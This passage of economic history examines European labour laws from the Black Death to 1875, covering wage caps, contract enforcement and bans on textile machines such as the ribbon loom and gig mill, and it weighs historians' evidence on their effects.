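In the plain the population held steady or grew, and sharecropping contracts became worse for the peasants during a severe labour shortage. Cohn's explanation, better soil and much lower taxes, fits the years both before and after the councils dropped these laws in 1364, since the plain kept its people for decades afterwards. Fear of the laws might explain why people stayed before 1364, when courts heard few cases, but not why they stayed later.

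People left the mountains instead. Few citizens owned land there, and by the early fifteenth century taxes were up to 32 times the rate near the city walls. The village of Mangona had over a thousand people in the early 1350s, after the first plague, and 138 in 1412. Most of those who left the mountains crossed the Apennines into other states, where Florentine courts could not reach them. Florence was losing taxpayers and soldiers on its borders.

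So in 1364 the councils changed course and offered six years free of property tax, indirect taxes and military service to any farm worker who came back with his family. By 1434 they had passed 27 such laws, some with exemptions of up to 20 years. Orvieto, Pisa, Siena and Venice had begun offering privileges to newcomers in 1348 or 1349. Some peasants near the borders moved to another state for its exemption, then returned home when it ran out to claim a new one. An English labourer could escape his local constable by walking for a morning, but he was still under the same law.

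### Did the English law hold wages down?

The Low Countries, roughly today's Belgium and the Netherlands, give the best comparison because so many wage records survive there. Town councils had long set pay for some cloth workers, and after the plague Saint-Omer, in the same region, raised its textile wages three times. But Munro found no general wage ordinance there like England's. If the English law had much effect, English wages should have lagged behind those in the Low Countries.

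Cohn reports the results of *The jump‐start of the Holland economy* (Van Bavel and Van Zanden, 2005), which measured wages in grams of silver. After the plague, fourteenth-century wages rose by 40 per cent in England and 100 per cent in Ghent. If English wages would otherwise have kept pace with Ghent's, they ended up 30 per cent below that level (1.4 ÷ 2.0 = 0.7).

Munro measured what the wages could buy, and on that measure English builders did no worse than Flemish ones. For each country he built a price index from a fixed basket of food, drink and cloth (plus fuel in England) and divided wages by it. Each index of real wages averages 100 over 1451–75, so the indexes can be used to compare changes over time but not levels. For master builders in the smaller towns of southern England, the index rose from 55.5 in the early 1340s to 61.6 in the early 1370s. For those in Bruges, it fell from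 89.9 in 1349–50 to 62.3 in the late 1350s and was still only 77.4 in the late 1380s.

The two results can both be right. A Bruges master earned 5 Flemish pence a day in 1349 and 12 in 1387, while Flemish prices rose by 147 per cent. If, for illustration, the Flemish penny had lost a sixth of its silver in those years, 12 new pence would have contained as much silver as 10 old ones, and the silver wage would have doubled. Yet the 12 pence would have bought about 3 per cent less than the 5 pence had, because silver itself bought less once half the people had died and the coins remained.

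Munro's *Builders' Wages in Southern England and the Southern Low Countries, 1346-1500* rejects silver as a yardstick for this sort of comparison and counts baskets of goods instead. Baskets are the right measure of a worker's standard of living, but Van Bavel and Van Zanden found the same gap between England and the Low Countries when they measured wages in wheat, so measuring in silver cannot be the whole explanation. Munro's Flemish basket also leaves out meat and fish, for lack of prices. He measures the change in Bruges from 1349–50, in the middle of the epidemic, so his figures would miss any jump in pay before then.

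The timing of wage changes is slight evidence that the English law held wages down. Real wages in the smaller English towns fell by a fifth between the early 1340s and the early 1350s, when villages were earning tax relief from their neighbours' fines. They recovered in the late 1350s, after the relief ended. But prices were soaring in the early 1350s, and real wages fell even more in Bruges, which had no such law.

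Munro himself thinks that the law did little. Money wages followed much the same pattern in both countries, staying fixed for decades at a time, and in England the pattern continued for centuries after anyone enforced the medieval laws. Stewards openly recorded illegal wages in their manor accounts. London's council ignored the national rate of 3d. a day for builders and set a maximum of 6d. in summer. Employers could sometimes push wages down on their own, as happened on many manors of the bishop of Winchester in 1367–8, but the higher rates were back by 1375.

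Other differences between the countries muddy the comparison:

- **Plague deaths.** Historians once thought that Ghent and Bruges had escaped the Black Death, but the evidence now points to heavy losses there. If Flanders did lose fewer people than England, its wages should have risen less, which would make Ghent's lead harder to explain without the English law. Holland suffered less and kept growing, so it is a worse match. Van Bavel, in *The Organisation of Markets*, treats Flanders and eastern England as regions that the plague hit hard.
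- **Coinage.** England made one small cut in the weight of its silver coins, in 1351, and then left them alone for sixty years. Flanders debased repeatedly until 1389. Mayhew and Ball (2022), in *Debasement and demography in England and France in the Later Middle Ages*, argue that the countries that debased more had rising prices and an earlier recovery in population.
- **Towns and lords.** Ghent was a large industrial city, and cloth output there and in Bruges and Ypres recovered strongly in the 1350s. Van Bavel and Van Zanden trace Holland's development partly to its high wages and the absence of feudal restrictions. English lords still had serfs, so serfdom may have held down wages that the silver comparison would credit to the statute.

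Scotland might make a better control, since it had no such law and shared a border with England, but Cohn complains that historians have never asked how that affected wages there. On the present evidence, the English law may have slowed wage growth for a few years in the early 1350s. An effect as large as 30 per cent over the rest of the century is unlikely, because enforcement weakened after 1359 and employers in Ghent had many other reasons to pay more.

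Flemish authorities cut wages by law once, in 1390, and the cut held for a few years. Duke Philip the Bold had raised the silver content of the coinage by 31.6 per cent, and his government and many towns ordered wages to fall to match. Master builders in Bruges went from 12 pence a day to 9. The 9 new pence held as much silver as 11.8 old ones, so employers who obeyed were offering almost as much silver as before. Some reports describe riots, because prices took time to fall and builders' real wages dropped by 30 per cent at first. The cloth finishers of Kortrijk appealed to the duke's councillors and got a proposed cut of 22 per cent reduced to 12 per cent. By 1397 Bruges builders were earning 10 pence, and prices had fallen so far that they were better off than before the reform.

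### Fear or self-interest?

Most historians have explained the labour laws by supply and demand: workers were scarce, pay rose and employers used the state to push it back down. Cohn thinks the laws came from fear, because elites had just lived through an epidemic and believed greedy workers were overturning the social order. A Florentine decree of October 1348 complained that many citizens had suddenly become poor while "the poor had become rich". The French law of 1354 accused labourers of working when they pleased and spending the rest of their time in taverns. Cohn compares these laws with the persecution of Jews, Catalans and beggars in the same years.

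Cohn's main evidence is that the laws follow no consistent pattern. England and Florence aimed at farm workers, while France and the Spanish kingdoms aimed mostly at craftsmen. The type of government does not explain the difference. Siena's merchant oligarchy fell to a revolt in 1355 and Florence had a workers' revolution in 1378, but neither changed wage policy much. Cohn also relies on Munro's finding that real wages fell or barely rose for decades, so workers had not been exploiting their employers. English nobles' income from their estates fell by only about 10 per cent between the 1340s and 1370, although half the population had died in many areas.

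The point about real wages is weaker than it looks, because an employer in 1349 had no price index. He knew that a reaper wanted twice last year's money, and a cap would have saved him money even if bread had also gone up. The variety of the laws is also compatible with self-interest if interests varied. In Florence, craftsmen sat on the councils and some owned farms. They capped the pay of the people who worked their land but not their own earnings. The reversal of 1364 followed the loss of taxpayers and soldiers, as Cohn shows.

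Rulers were already holding down pay before the plague. Around 1235 the authorities in Rouen banned weavers from gathering at a hiring place because they had used it to push up their rates. In 1285, Rivière notes, the drapers who employed the weavers persuaded a royal court to uphold the ban. *Un des plus anciens maximums des prix et des salaires* (2023) examines the maximum for prices and wages that the French crown issued in 1307 for visits by the pope and the king to Poitiers. Cohn argues, however, that the earlier rules were local or much less detailed, and that only after 1348 did governments across Europe start setting wages for whole regions and kingdoms.

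Cohn is probably right that panic explains why so many laws appeared within three years. But panic does not explain whom the laws targeted, or why Pedro of Aragon gave up in 1352 while Castile was still renewing its caps in 1369. Cohn admits that he cannot explain that contrast either.

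## Wage assessments and labour contracts in England, 1388–1875

By 1388, England's legal wage rates were 37 years old and well below what many employers paid. Parliament met at Cambridge that year and passed a new statute, whose successors governed English workers until 1875. Over that time the wage caps loosened and then disappeared, but Parliament kept the rules that tied workers to their employers and extended them to new industries.

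### The Statute of Cambridge

The 1388 statute capped the yearly pay of farm servants across the country. Whittle and Lambrecht (2023), in *Labour Laws in Preindustrial Europe*, list 10s. for a master carter or shepherd, 7s. for a plough driver and 6s. for a dairywoman. Anyone who paid or took more forfeited the excess for a first offence, double for a second and treble for a third. A worker caught once therefore lost only the overpayment, the same weakness that the penalties had in the 1350s.

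Parliament put more effort into controlling where people worked and what trade they followed. Anyone who had worked at the plough or cart up to the age of twelve had to stay in farming. Craftsmen and apprentices whose trades could wait had to help bring in the harvest. Workers who left the district at the end of a term needed a sealed letter giving the reason for the journey and the date of return, and constables could put those without one in the stocks.

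The letter was a response to the Commons' complaint of 1376 that nobody could find runaway servants. A constable could check whether a stranger on the road had a letter without waiting for a neighbour's accusation.

By the 1390s Lincolnshire juries had shifted their attention from excessive pay to broken contracts, and Whittle and Lambrecht find the same change more widely after 1400. Employers continued to sue runaway servants in the Court of Common Pleas, frequently in the early fifteenth century and less often after 1460. Defences survive for 82 people whom London employers sued in the fifteenth century. Thirty said they had never agreed to the job, eleven that they had left with permission, and seven that the employer had not paid or fed them properly. Only one admitted the charge. Some defendants were surely lying, but employers may also have used the law to harass people who had left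 for good reason.

### Caps that followed wages

In 1390 Parliament let justices of the peace set day rates for craftsmen and labourers in their counties, taking account of the price of food. It set national rates again in 1446, 1495 and 1515, and from 1560 counties again set their own.

The legal rates rose under both systems. In 1431 the Norfolk justices allowed the best ploughmen and carters 13s. 4d. a year, a third more than the 1388 rate for a master carter. In 1446 a chief carter could take 24s., counting his clothing allowance as pay, and in 1495 he could take 25s. A woman servant's maximum rose from 6s. in 1388 to 14s. in 1446 and was still 14s. in 1495. Parliament was raising the caps to follow market wages, which made them easier to obey but less effective at holding wages down.

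The caps still mattered in some places. When Parliament tried to revive wage regulation in 1495, people in Kent rebelled. The caps on servants' yearly wages had hardly changed in fifty years, so the rebels were probably objecting to the prospect of enforcement.

### The Statute of Artificers

In December 1558 Elizabeth I had a committee of senior lawyers prepare business for Parliament. Its 23 proposals included a return to local wage rates. The House of Commons discussed them in 1559 without result, took them up again in 1563 and spent three months amending them. The resulting Statute of Artificers repealed all the earlier labour laws. Some of its own clauses overlapped, and others partly contradicted each other. Whittle and Lambrecht treat the statute as a continuation of the medieval laws, which seems right, since Parliament had tried most of its main ideas by 1390. Other historians, such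 as S. T. Bindoff and Donald Woodward, saw it as new.

Aucoin, in *Levels of Labour Law Enforcement in Early Modern England*, identifies three main mechanisms:

- **Wage assessment.** Every year the justices of each county had to meet and publish maximum rates, and a justice who stayed away without good reason owed £10. By the early seventeenth century some lists covered about sixty occupations and tasks. An employer who paid more than the published rate risked a £5 fine and ten days in prison, and a worker who took more risked 21 days.
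- **Compulsory service.** Justices could order people aged 12 to 60 who had no property or trade to work on a farm for a year. In towns they could put unmarried women between 12 and 40 to work by the year, week or day. A servant needed a sealed testimonial to leave one parish for a job in another. A servant who left early could go to prison, while an employer who dismissed one early risked a fine of 40s. at most.
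- **Apprenticeship.** Nobody could practise a craft without serving at least seven years as an apprentice, and many trades were open only to the children of parents with enough property.

The justices enforced all this mainly at quarter sessions, the county courts that they held four times a year.

Parliament admitted in the preamble that the old maximums had become too low for current prices, and it promised the hired worker "a convenient proportion of wages" in good times and bad. A yearly assessment could meet that promise if the justices kept their lists up to date. But in many counties they reissued the old list for years at a time, which satisfied the statute and took little work.

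### Did the assessments hold pay down?

On paper the 1563 fine of £5 (100s.) was a strong deterrent. It was more than two and a half years' pay for a good farm servant, whom the Northamptonshire justices allowed 36s. 8d. a year in 1560. The fine alone should have deterred a farmer who stood to gain, say, 5s. a year by outbidding his neighbours for a good ploughman, if he thought his chance of punishment was above one in twenty.

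Comparisons of assessed and actual pay, including R. Keith Kelsall's 1938 study, show that some employers paid more than the legal maximum. They either thought they were very unlikely to be punished or hid the extra pay well. Most wage assessments covered only cash, so an employer could add food, clothing or grain. The statute refers to "secret ways and meanes" of paying above the rate.

Whittle and Lambrecht warn against taking this evasion as proof of failure, since a cap that people sometimes break can still slow the rise in pay. For much of the period, though, there was probably little upward pressure on pay to slow. England's population roughly doubled between the 1540s and the 1650s, and real wages fell. With so many people looking for work, most farmers could hire at or below the legal rate, so the cap did not constrain them.

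Reissued lists are also hard to interpret. If a list stayed the same for ten years, the justices may have stopped paying attention, or money wages may have been in one of their long flat stretches, leaving nothing to revise.

The clearest sign that the caps worked comes from the wages of women hired by the year. Whittle and Lambrecht cite long series of women's wages indicating that legal maximums held down these workers' earnings. From the Black Death to the late 1500s, a woman could earn more per day from casual work than from yearly service. Part of the gap may have arisen because servants accepted lower pay in return for a bed and regular meals all year. But constables could also order a young woman without property into service, and under that threat she could not easily hold out for higher pay.

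Few records show how often people were ordered into work. In 1551 a Norfolk court ordered Robert Gyllam, a strong man of about twenty with no land or craft, to work on a farm for a year. Most people in his position would not appear in court records, because cases usually reached court only when somebody resisted, and many may have found a job themselves to avoid such an order. Whittle and Lambrecht argue that the law's power came mainly from this threat, which is plausible but hard to test with court records.

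Magistrates used compulsory service most when deaths were high or the population was growing slowly. The practice faded after about 1700. As the population grew faster in the eighteenth century, parish officials could get the same result by threatening to withhold poor relief from parents whose children were old enough to work.

### Why Parliament repealed the wage clauses

The power to set maximum rates could also be used to set minimum ones. In 1604 Parliament ordered clothiers to pay their workers at least the assessed rate, with a fine of 10s. for each breach, and barred clothiers who were justices from setting rates in their own trade. By the eighteenth century, textile workers were the most likely to ask for an assessment.

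In 1812 the cotton weavers of Glasgow, whose pay had been falling, asked the local justices to set their rates. Scotland's highest civil court confirmed that the justices had the power, and the justices approved a list of rates. The manufacturers refused to pay them. Weavers across Scotland then went on strike, and the authorities imprisoned their leaders. In 1813 Parliament abolished the justices' power to set wages in both England and Scotland.

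By then many politicians believed that the market should set wages, and they called the old clauses obsolete. The timing also suggests a more practical reason. The clauses had gone largely unused for decades without objection, and Parliament repealed them within months of a serious attempt to make employers pay more. The next year it repealed the apprenticeship rules. Bennett (2010) notes that the labour regulations were repealed only after heated debate, by which time they had shaped employment law across the British Empire.

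### Prison for leaving a job

Parliament did not apply the same reasoning to labour contracts. The 1563 statute most clearly covered farm workers. As industry grew, Parliament extended the law to other trades through a series of acts, which Naidu and Yuchtman trace up to the nineteenth century in *Web Appendix to "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*. Together these acts are known as master and servant law. Under the act of 1823, a magistrate could send a worker who left before the end of a contract to prison for up to three months with hard labour, while an employer who broke the same contract owed only money.

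Prison could be a real deterrent here. Imagine a miner who has contracted for a year at 20s. a week. With 30 weeks left, a neighbouring pit offers him 26s. His gain from leaving is

G = 6 × 30 = 180s.

Three months in prison would cost him 13 weeks' pay at the new rate, or 338s. That would deter him if he thought the chance of prison was above 53 per cent (180 ÷ 338). A fine of 40s. would not deter him even if it was certain. The chance of prosecution could be high, because his old employer knew his name, wanted him back and could probably guess where he had gone.

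In the 1860s employers in England and Wales brought roughly 10,000 of these cases a year. In *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) asked whether employers prosecuted workers more often when those workers had better offers elsewhere. To separate the demand for labour from other changes during a boom, they used changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal, which affected the demand for labour much more in places that produced those goods than elsewhere. If prosecutions rose in coal districts after a jump in the price of coal, but not in farming districts, the demand for miners was the likely cause.

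Prosecutions rose with demand in all three industries. The proposed explanation is that workers and employers were sharing risk. An employer promised not to cut wages in a slump, and in return the worker accepted less than the market rate in a boom. Without the threat of prison, the worker would have taken the steady wage in bad years and left in good ones, and employers would have stopped offering such contracts.

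Parliament made fines the usual penalty in 1867 and abolished criminal prosecution for ordinary breaches of contract in 1875, after a long campaign by trade unions and after many working men in the towns had gained the vote. Wages then rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions, and responded more strongly to changes in demand. Both results fit the risk-sharing explanation, which implies that the law had given workers lower but steadier pay, and that ending prosecution was a mixed gain for those who preferred a regular income to a higher one.

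*Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"* (Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the original regression tables and then varied the methods. The findings held up in half of the checks. The t- and z-scores, which measure an estimate's size relative to its uncertainty, were on average 74 per cent as large as in the original. At that rate a score of 2.5 becomes 1.85, just below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

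Two checks weakened the original result most. In the first, Campbell and colleagues compared master and servant cases with other prosecutions in the same places, since a boom might bring more cases of every kind, for instance by filling a town with young men. The original result was partly sensitive to this comparison. In the second, they allowed each region to have its own good and bad years. Coal and cotton were concentrated in a few regions, so this check discards much of the variation that the original method relied on, and a weaker result is less worrying here than in the first check.

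The wage result has another possible weakness, because the counties with the most prosecutions were mostly industrial and their wages might have pulled ahead after 1875 anyway. The finding that employers prosecuted more in booms is easy to believe, since they had more workers to lose, but the size of the wage effect is much less certain.

### Denmark's farmhands

Denmark is a cleaner test because its government imposed a restriction instead of lifting one. In 1733 it severely limited country people's right to work away from their birthplace. This gave landowners, who wanted cheaper labour, a captive workforce. Landowners also chose which young men served in the militia, so they could easily punish a farmhand who caused trouble.

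*Monopsony Power and Wages* (Gary, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) uses wage records from the archives of eighteenth-century estates. Monopsony is an employer's power to set low pay because workers have few other employers to turn to. The paper compares the change in farmhands' wages after 1733 with the change for other workers, whom the restriction affected less. It finds a strong negative effect on farmhands' wages.

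This comparison could exaggerate the damage. If farmhands could no longer take jobs in other trades, workers in those trades faced less competition and their pay may have gone up. The gap would then widen even if farm wages did not fall. Gary and colleagues again found that farmhands' wages suffered when they used Scania as a comparison. Denmark had lost this neighbouring province to Sweden in 1658, and the restriction did not apply there.

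They also tried to find out how the restriction lowered pay. It may have kept country boys from becoming apprentices in towns, leaving more of them competing for farm work, but the evidence for this was only suggestive.

Workers found ways round the restriction, as *The effect of serfdom on labor markets* (Jensen, Radu and colleagues) acknowledges, and some historians therefore doubt that it mattered much. The wage evidence partly answers this objection. Some farmhands surely slipped away, but if all of them could have escaped easily, landowners would have had to keep paying the old rates.

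### Holding workers and holding wages

On this evidence, the law may have been better at keeping workers in place than at keeping wages down. The contract rules lasted 62 years longer than the wage clauses, and employers used them far more.

However, the long survival of the contract rules is weak evidence that they worked. Every suit against a runaway servant concerned a worker who had already left. The rules may have lasted partly because they cost the government very little, since employers made the accusations.

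The Danish and Victorian results also undermine the distinction between capping wages and restricting movement. In both cases, a restriction on leaving appears to have lowered pay without any official setting wages for farmhands or miners. The threat of compulsion may also have lowered pay for Englishwomen in yearly service, who faced a wage cap as well. Restricting movement seems to have held wages down more effectively than setting a maximum.

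Enforcement worked under favourable conditions, though. Danish landowners lived near the people they controlled, and Victorian magistrates had police forces and railways to help find runaways. The shocks were also much smaller than the plague. A miner in a coal boom might gain a few shillings a week by leaving, and he could expect the boom to end. After 1349 the labour shortage lasted for generations, and English labourers left in large numbers even though they could already be imprisoned for breaking their contracts.

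## Laws protecting textile workers from machines, 1551–1824

While English employers were suing runaway servants, textile workers in many parts of Europe were asking rulers to restrain their employers. Some wanted a particular machine banned. Others wanted a limit on how many looms one man could own, or a minimum rate of pay. The most frequently banned machine was a loom for weaving ribbons.

### The ribbon loom

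A weaver at an ordinary loom made one ribbon at a time. A ribbon loom, which Londoners called a Dutch loom or engine loom, had a row of shuttles that moved together, each weaving its own ribbon. Some models had a mechanism underneath that a boy could work without knowing how to weave. By the 1660s one person could make up to sixteen ribbons at once, though output per worker rose less than sixteenfold. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, puts London's engine looms at up to eight times as productive as a hand loom, so each could put as many as seven weavers out of work unless people bought more ribbon.

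The first ban on the ribbon loom was in Danzig, where historians generally accept that it was suppressed around 1579. The Italian writer Secondo Lancellotti reported in 1636 that the city's council also had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned, but he had this second-hand and it may be a legend. Weavers in Leiden rioted over the loom in about 1620, and the magistrates banned it. The States General, the federal assembly of the Dutch Republic, restricted it in 1623, repeated the order in 1639 and 1648, and loosened it in 1661. Nuremberg and the Spanish Netherlands banned the loom in 1664, and Cologne in 1676. In 1685 Emperor Leopold I prohibited the sale of its ribbons throughout the Holy Roman Empire.

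Loom owners had a strong incentive to break these laws. If an engine loom did the work of eight hand looms, its owner saved up to seven weavers' pay a year, less the cost of the loom. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, only a penalty worth 70 years of a weaver's pay would have deterred him. Inside a town, though, the chance was probably much higher, because the loom was bulky and neighbouring weavers had good reason to report it.

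A ban on trade was harder to enforce, because an inspector at a fair saw only the ribbon. Epstein notes that guild inspectors in general could check the finished product but seldom how it was made. When the government of the Spanish Netherlands issued its ban in 1664, it complained that traders were already smuggling in loom-made ribbon from Vianen and Culemborg, two small lordships to the north that made their own laws.

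### How Basel gained from other people's bans

The Dutch also banned exports of the loom. Burghartz's *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus*, a history of early capitalism in Basel, describes how the merchant Emanuel Hoffmann smuggled one out of Haarlem in 1667 and persuaded the Basel council to let him use it. Three years later the city had 22 of the looms. The guild ribbon weavers complained that the merchants would ruin them, and that the Empire might shut out all Basel ribbon as inferior goods. The merchants offered to pay a new export duty on the looms' output, and the council sided with them.

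Basel became the Empire's leading supplier of silk ribbon in the 1680s, the decade of the imperial ban, and by 1690 it had 222 looms. In 1719 the braid makers of Augsburg got Emperor Charles VI to renew the ban. Basel's board of merchants warned that several thousand people in the city and its villages would starve. Its diplomats achieved little at the imperial court in Vienna, but in Frankfurt they reached a fairly cheap settlement that kept the Frankfurt fair open to Basel traders. The fair was the traders' most important outlet, so the settlement spared them the worst harm the ban could have done.

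The ban may still have hurt Basel's trade, which hardly grew between 1700 and 1720 and took off only in the 1740s. But the flat years included a long European war, and Burghartz does not blame the ban for them. By 1786 there were 2,206 looms, mostly in village homes. If each did the work of eight hand looms, together they did the work of about 17,600 hand weavers, more than the city's population of some 15,000.

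Basel's council had profited from a smuggled loom, but it tried to stop others from doing the same. In 1722 it forbade people in the countryside to send looms abroad, and in 1737 it forbade workers in the ribbon trade to take jobs with foreign employers, on pain of losing their property. Weavers left anyway. Hans Peter Thommen took a group to Potsdam in 1731, and Marx von Känel escaped from a Basel gaol and opened a ribbon factory outside Vienna with a privilege from Empress Maria Theresa in 1762.

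Rulers who had kept the ribbon loom out eventually allowed it, and Saxony subsidised it. Frederick II of Prussia authorised the loom in 1749 for all the guild ribbon makers in his lands. He explained in the edict that their hand looms were slow and needed many workers, so Swiss and Dutch ribbon, which was much cheaper, was pouring into the country. He also ordered the guilds to stop treating journeymen who worked on the loom as dishonoured. Saxony, which had banned the loom in 1720, offered 50 thalers in 1765 for every new one that could weave twelve to fifteen silk ribbons at once.

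The bans kept the machine out of many workshops, in Saxony for almost a century after Hoffmann brought one to Basel. They did much less to protect the weavers' livelihoods, because the weavers still had to compete with ribbons made on the machine.

It is harder to show that a particular town lost its industry because of a ban. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Manufacturing Silk*, Cologne lost its leading place in German silk to Krefeld in the late seventeenth century, about when Cologne's council prohibited the loom. But Krefeld also welcomed Protestant merchant families fleeing persecution, who brought capital and contacts, so it might have overtaken Cologne without the ban.

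### Did guilds block technology?

Many of the bans came at the request of guilds, associations of master craftsmen with legal control over a trade in their town. Historians disagree about how much guilds held back technology in general.

Epstein argues that guilds existed mainly to organise training and that they spread techniques as skilled workers moved from town to town. He does expect them to resist machines like the ribbon loom, because a master who had spent years learning a skill wanted inventions that made the skill more valuable or saved him materials, and had reason to fight anything that let an unskilled worker replace him. But guild members seldom agreed among themselves. In London the wholesalers and richer masters of the Weavers' Company brought in engine looms over the protests of the small masters and journeymen. Town councils tended to help the small masters mainly when trade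 was bad. Governments could be as hostile to new machines as any guild. In 1728 French state inspectors destroyed new machinery in Languedoc that resembled the gig mill. If one guild refused an invention, another was likely to adopt it.

In *The Economics of Guilds*, Ogilvie describes guilds as an arrangement that benefited masters and rulers at everyone else's expense. The masters got a monopoly, the rulers got a share of the profits in fees and loans, and both had reason to keep out anything that threatened this income. She accepts that guilds sometimes adopted new techniques but argues that their net effect on innovation was negative. She relies mainly on comparisons between strong and weak guilds. The woollen industry of Brno, in Moravia, began growing rapidly as soon as its weavers' guilds lost control of entry and technology in the 1760s. English textile machines reached the German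 lands first in Saxony, where rulers had weakened the guilds, and in the Rhineland, where a manufacturer opposed by one town's guild could get a permit from a neighbouring state.

The two also disagree about evasion. Epstein treats the widespread breaking of guild rules as a sign that the rules mattered little. Ogilvie replies that a rule people break still has effects, because it pushes them into a black market with higher costs and risks. People would hardly have paid so heavily to join guilds, fight them or get round them if the privileges had been worthless. She later extended the case in *The European Guilds*, which is based on a database of guild actions.

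Epstein cites the ribbon loom as a machine that survived local opposition. Danzig suppressed it around 1579, but Holland granted a patent in 1604 and it was in London by about 1614. Ogilvie cites it as a machine whose products most European states shut out. Epstein's remark about refusal and adoption describes the loom's spread well, but his defence of guilds fits poorly with Basel, which got the loom because its council overruled the guild.

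Basel's silk dyers, who had no machine to compete with, did better than its ribbon weavers. In 1745 their guild persuaded the council to stop the ribbon manufacturers from dyeing their own silk, and the rule lasted. The manufacturers had been sending yarn to Zurich, Bern and even Holland for dyeing because they thought the local colours poor. After 1745 the dyers seem to have met the manufacturers' needs better, taken on more workers as demand grew and given the manufacturers a say in prices.

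### The gig mill act

After weavers wove a woollen cloth and a fulling mill pounded it thick, other workers raised the loose fibres by brushing the cloth with teasels, the prickly heads of a plant. Shearmen, called croppers in Yorkshire, then cut the raised fibres, or nap, level with heavy hand shears. A gig mill did the brushing by machine, with teasels set on a turning cylinder.

The English act of 1551–2 banned gig mills, with a fine of £5 per cloth. Parliament justified the ban by saying that the mills damaged the cloth and cheated buyers, and the preamble did not mention workers' jobs. This wording mattered 250 years later, when the shearmen tried to use the act to save their jobs.

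Compliance with the ban on gig mills was patchy. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, notes that London clothworkers were complaining about the machines in the time of Charles I, and that by 1802 similar machinery had been running in Gloucestershire for some time. In neighbouring Wiltshire, clothiers introduced it only around 1802, and riots followed. The same law covered both counties, so it cannot alone explain the delay in Wiltshire. The shearmen's willingness to fight is a likelier reason, though the counties may also have made different kinds of cloth. The Leeds manufacturer William Hirst later claimed that Yorkshire cloth made before 1813 could not withstand gig finishing. If he was right, the ban had little to do with the scarcity of gig mills there.

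In July 1802 attackers burned down Littleton Mill in Wiltshire, and the authorities hanged a young shearmen's apprentice, Thomas Helliker, for it the next year. Meanwhile, woollen workers in the west of England collected money, hired an attorney and prosecuted employers under the old statutes. Tudor laws of this kind usually let anyone sue and keep half the fine, so the workers did not have to wait for an official to act.

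The workers had found a way to raise the chance of punishment, and the employers went to Parliament. In 1803 Parliament suspended legal proceedings under the woollen laws for a year, and it renewed the suspension every year until 1809. The gig mill act had been neglected for two and a half centuries, and Parliament disabled it within about a year of a serious attempt to enforce it. Parliament did the same to the wage clauses in 1813, after the Glasgow weavers tried to use them.

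### The committee of 1806

A parliamentary committee took evidence on whether to revive the old laws or repeal them. Its members mostly asked about the quality of cloth finished on gig mills. Once witnesses had convinced them that the machine finished cloth at least as well as hand workers did, the members saw no reason to enforce the ban. There was also doubt about whether the mills of 1802 were the same machines that the Tudor Parliament had banned.

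No existing law mentioned the shearing frame, which cut the nap by machine. Benjamin Gott had introduced it at Leeds, and employers who used it could do without some of their croppers. Even strict enforcement of the act of 1551–2 would therefore not have stopped the frame from replacing the cutting half of the croppers' work.

The committee gave more attention to the small clothiers of Yorkshire. They bought wool, made it into cloth at home with their families and a few journeymen, and sold it unfinished in the market halls of Leeds, Halifax, Huddersfield and Bradford. They feared that factories would turn them into hired hands. They asked Parliament to enforce an act of 1555 that limited the number of looms under one roof, and to keep the seven-year apprenticeship that the 1563 statute required.

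The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* found that the factories around Leeds, which had caused most of the alarm, made at most 8,000 pieces of cloth a year. Officials at the fulling mills, where almost all cloth had to go, recorded about 466,000 pieces in 1805 (300,237 broad and 165,847 narrow). The factories' share was therefore under 2 per cent. Output had risen by about 125,000 pieces since 1792, and the small clothiers had made nearly all of the increase.

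These figures suited the clothiers' question but not the croppers' complaint. A cropper finished cloth for merchants whoever had woven it, so his job depended on how many merchants bought a shearing frame, which the committee's count of factory cloth did not measure. A small factory share also did not mean that there were few machines, because the home clothiers themselves already took their wool and cloth to public mills, where machines did the work for a small fee.

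The croppers' best hope of keeping their jobs was for the woollen trade to grow. The committee's own returns show that broadcloth output rose by 58 per cent in thirteen years, although *The Industrial Revolution* states that the trade had no prospect of expanding. Growth at that pace could offset a fall of up to 37 per cent in the labour needed per piece (1 − 1/1.58). A larger fall would put croppers out of work, and a machine that a few men could run was likely to cause one.

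The committee concluded that fears of the factory were "at present at least, wholly without foundation". It reasoned that merchants who bought cloth in the halls needed less capital and avoided the trouble of supervising workers, and that several factory owners reportedly kept going only because they had already paid for the buildings. It also praised the home system for spreading losses in a slump, because small masters tended to keep their journeymen on. Within a few decades, though, factories had displaced most of the home clothiers, so the 2 per cent share had been a poor guide to where the trade was heading.

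The members' case did not depend on the forecast. They wrote that even if merchants had shown a general wish to set up factories, this would not have been "a disposition to be counteracted by positive law". In their view, every man had a right to use his capital as he liked so long as he did not infringe the rights or property of others. The committee did not count a worker's skill, or his seven years of apprenticeship, as such property. Many woollen workers did, and production figures could not have settled that disagreement.

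In 1809 Parliament repealed nearly 40 laws on the woollen trade, including the gig mill act, the limit on looms and the apprenticeship rule for woollen workers.

### The wage bill, apprenticeship and the Luddites

Cotton weavers asked for a minimum wage instead of a ban on machines. Their pay had fallen steeply, mostly because so many people had taken up weaving and war had disrupted trade. Machines were not yet the main cause, since Britain had only about 2,400 power looms as late as 1813, against more than 200,000 cotton handloom weavers. In May 1808 the minister George Rose introduced a bill to let the authorities fix a minimum wage, but the Commons received it so badly that he withdrew it. Thousands of weavers gathered in Manchester, where soldiers killed one, and many went on strike.

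The seven-year apprenticeship rule of 1563 was the last general protection, and anyone who broke it risked a fine of 40s. a month. But judges had ruled that the law covered only trades that existed in 1563, so it never applied to the cotton industry, where the new machines were spreading fastest. London craftsmen nevertheless began a series of prosecutions after 1809. Petitions for keeping the rule reportedly carried about 300,000 signatures, against 2,000 for repeal. Parliament repealed the rule in 1814.

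By then some workers had given up on petitions. In March 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-operated frames, began breaking the frames of employers who paid low rates or turned out cheap stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth. They signed their threats as Ned Ludd, an invented leader. The frames were not new, and the knitters mostly objected to how employers used them. In 1812 they also promoted a bill against these practices, which passed the Commons but failed in the Lords.

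The Yorkshire croppers attacked new machines. In April 1812 about 150 of them stormed William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where soldiers and workmen fatally shot two attackers. Later that month a group of croppers murdered the mill owner William Horsfall.

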